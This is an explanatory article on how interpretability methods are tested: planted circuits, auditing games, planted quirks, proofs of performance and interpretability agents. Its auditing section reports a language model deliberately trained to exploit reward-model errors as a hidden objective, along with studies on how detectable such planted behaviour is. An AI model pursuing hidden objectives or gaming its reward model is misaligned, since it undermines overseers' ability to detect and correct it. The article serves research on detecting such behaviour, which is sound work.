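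Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so a method that works on them might fail on trained networks. InterpBench, a later collection, is meant to fix this. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that its makers trained new networks to respond to interchange interventions as the compiled ones do. The training also penalises any contribution from components outside the planted circuit. It produces more natural weights but discourages the redundancy that complicates real circuits, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small. A method that fails on InterpBench has a serious problem, but success there doesn't rule out failure on a network with several routes to the same answer.

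Researchers can plant answers for written descriptions too. Chandan Singh and colleagues built artificial modules that respond to a text according to how similar it is to a phrase such as "contains sarcasm". Their method recovered 88% of the phrases, and about 67% when they restricted the text it could search or added a lot of noise. Atkinson and Feucht suspect these figures are too high because the text came from the same dataset as the phrases.

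### Searching for a hidden objective

In auditing exercises, one group plants an undesirable behaviour in a model and others try to discover it. For one such exercise in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three discovered it. The unsuccessful team could only query the model, while the others also had its weights and training data.

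The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke behaviour that would reveal the model's objective. Their success does not show that any explanation of the model's components was correct, because an auditor can identify the objective without knowing which components implement it.

Planted behaviour may also be unusually easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing the military. They used seven training methods to make 61 models, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

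Most of the methods further trained a finished model on text about the quirk or examples of it. A more realistic method altered the data for an ordinary stage of training, so that the quirk developed along with other behaviour. The team also trained 96 "student" models on text from models that already had the quirk.

The team looked for the quirks with four techniques, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles examined text unrelated to the quirk, and an investigator tried to identify the quirk from their answers without being told what it was. The investigator was right 41.1% of the time on average for the directly trained models in the team's main results, which leave out some of the submarine models. It was right 10.8% of the time for models with the quirk built into ordinary training and 16.3% of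 the time for the students.

No simple rule predicted which models would be hard. Mixing unrelated text into the training data lowered the oracles' success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Rewriting the training data for the submarine quirk made the quirk harder to find, although the model showed it just as often. The techniques did best when researchers could compare the model with a version from before the quirk was planted. Such a comparison may not be available for a behaviour that arose naturally.

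The techniques may partly detect traces of unnatural training data. Szablewski and colleagues suggest this as one reason the students are harder to interpret, since they learned only from another model's ordinary-sounding output. But nobody knows which of these models most resembles one with a natural quirk. The realistic method changed only one stage of training, and small models with harmless habits may not be representative of large ones with harmful objectives. The study does, however, refute the assumption that techniques that succeed on models made in one way will also succeed on models made in another.

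### Proofs that use an explanation

A mathematical proof can test an explanation of a natural network even when it has no planted answer. The proof about group multiplication described earlier used an approach from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and colleagues. They trained small transformers to output the largest number in a list. As with group multiplication, a good explanation should allow a proof that is shorter than checking every input.

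Suppose each list contains four numbers, each with 64 possible values, so there are 64⁴, or nearly 17 million, possible lists. The explanation is that an attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. In a simplified version of the network, the proof needs only two tables of 64 × 64 entries, one with the attention scores and the other with the effect of copying each number.

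Say the first table shows that, for a certain group of lists, the largest number's attention score is at least 3.3 above that of any smaller number. The head turns scores into weights by taking exponentials and dividing by their total, so the weight on the largest number is at least

1 / (1 + 3e^(−3.3)) ≈ 0.90

Say the second table shows that copying the largest number puts the right answer's logit at least 10 ahead of any other, while copying a smaller number puts it at most 20 behind. The right answer's overall lead is then at least

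0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 20 = 7

The lead is positive, so the network is right on every list in the group. If the group contains 80% of all lists, accuracy is at least 80%. If the guaranteed weight were only 0.60, the same sum would give 6 − 8 = −2, and the proof would guarantee nothing, even if the network always answered correctly.

A false explanation usually yields a poor bound. If the head in fact attended to the first number in the list, the first table would not show the required gap in scores. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing proofs on networks trained from 151 random seeds. They found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

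The method has been limited to small models mainly because a proof must allow for the worst case. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of size 0.1. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 1, but unless the signs are explained, the proof must allow for a total of 10. Later layers can magnify this possible error until the bound is useless. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of unexplained error as a main obstacle. A proof also needs a definition of the right answer for every input, which exists for finding the largest number in a list but not for predicting the next word of ordinary text.

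### Agents that test their own explanations

Language models can now do more of this work. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 that proposes what a component does, runs experiments and revises its explanation. They gave it six published circuits, including the one for indirect objects. Its explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones, but overall no better than those the same model wrote in one attempt from a fixed set of results.

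Agreement with published work is an unreliable test because the model may have read the papers during training, or the papers may be wrong. Researchers had labelled one head in a Pythia model a "previous token" head, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42%.

Khan and colleagues avoided both problems by using 84 planted circuits from InterpBench, with 163 components. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, states a hypothesis, plans an intervention and runs it. It has up to three attempts to find a hypothesis that it judges to be supported by the evidence. People rated each plan for 17 components from 0 to 2. A score of 2 means the experiment would fully test the hypothesis, and 1 means it would test it only indirectly or partly.

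| Model running the agent | Average rating of test plans | Code that ran without error | Quality of component descriptions, 0 to 1 | Circuits whose task it identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 52% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 80% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 93% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 0.71 | 62% | 0.25 | 25% |

One partial test concerned the hypothesis that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier words. The agent planned to disable part of the component and see whether performance fell. A fall would show that the component matters, but not that it works by combining information from earlier words.

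Without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps, an agent often ran no tests. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, running on the same Claude model. It intervened on the network in 15 cases, only observed it in 12, and in the other four worked out the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the network. Yet it identified the task as often as HyVE did on the same 31 circuits, so a correct answer is not evidence that the agent tested it.

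When the testing stage was removed from HyVE, the share of tasks identified fell by 14 percentage points with Gemini and 10 with Claude, but by only 3 with GPT-5.4 and 1 with Qwen. This also suggests that much of the agents' success came from good first guesses. Someone reading an agent's explanation therefore needs to see the experiments, including those that crashed or refuted an earlier hypothesis.

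Khan and colleagues also tested three of the models on a natural circuit, ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. They used the results of their own interventions as the correct answers. Claude described eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini, which had identified the most tasks in the planted circuits, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that only correlated with the answer for a cause of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but choosing an agent by its success on planted circuits would have meant choosing the one that did worst here.
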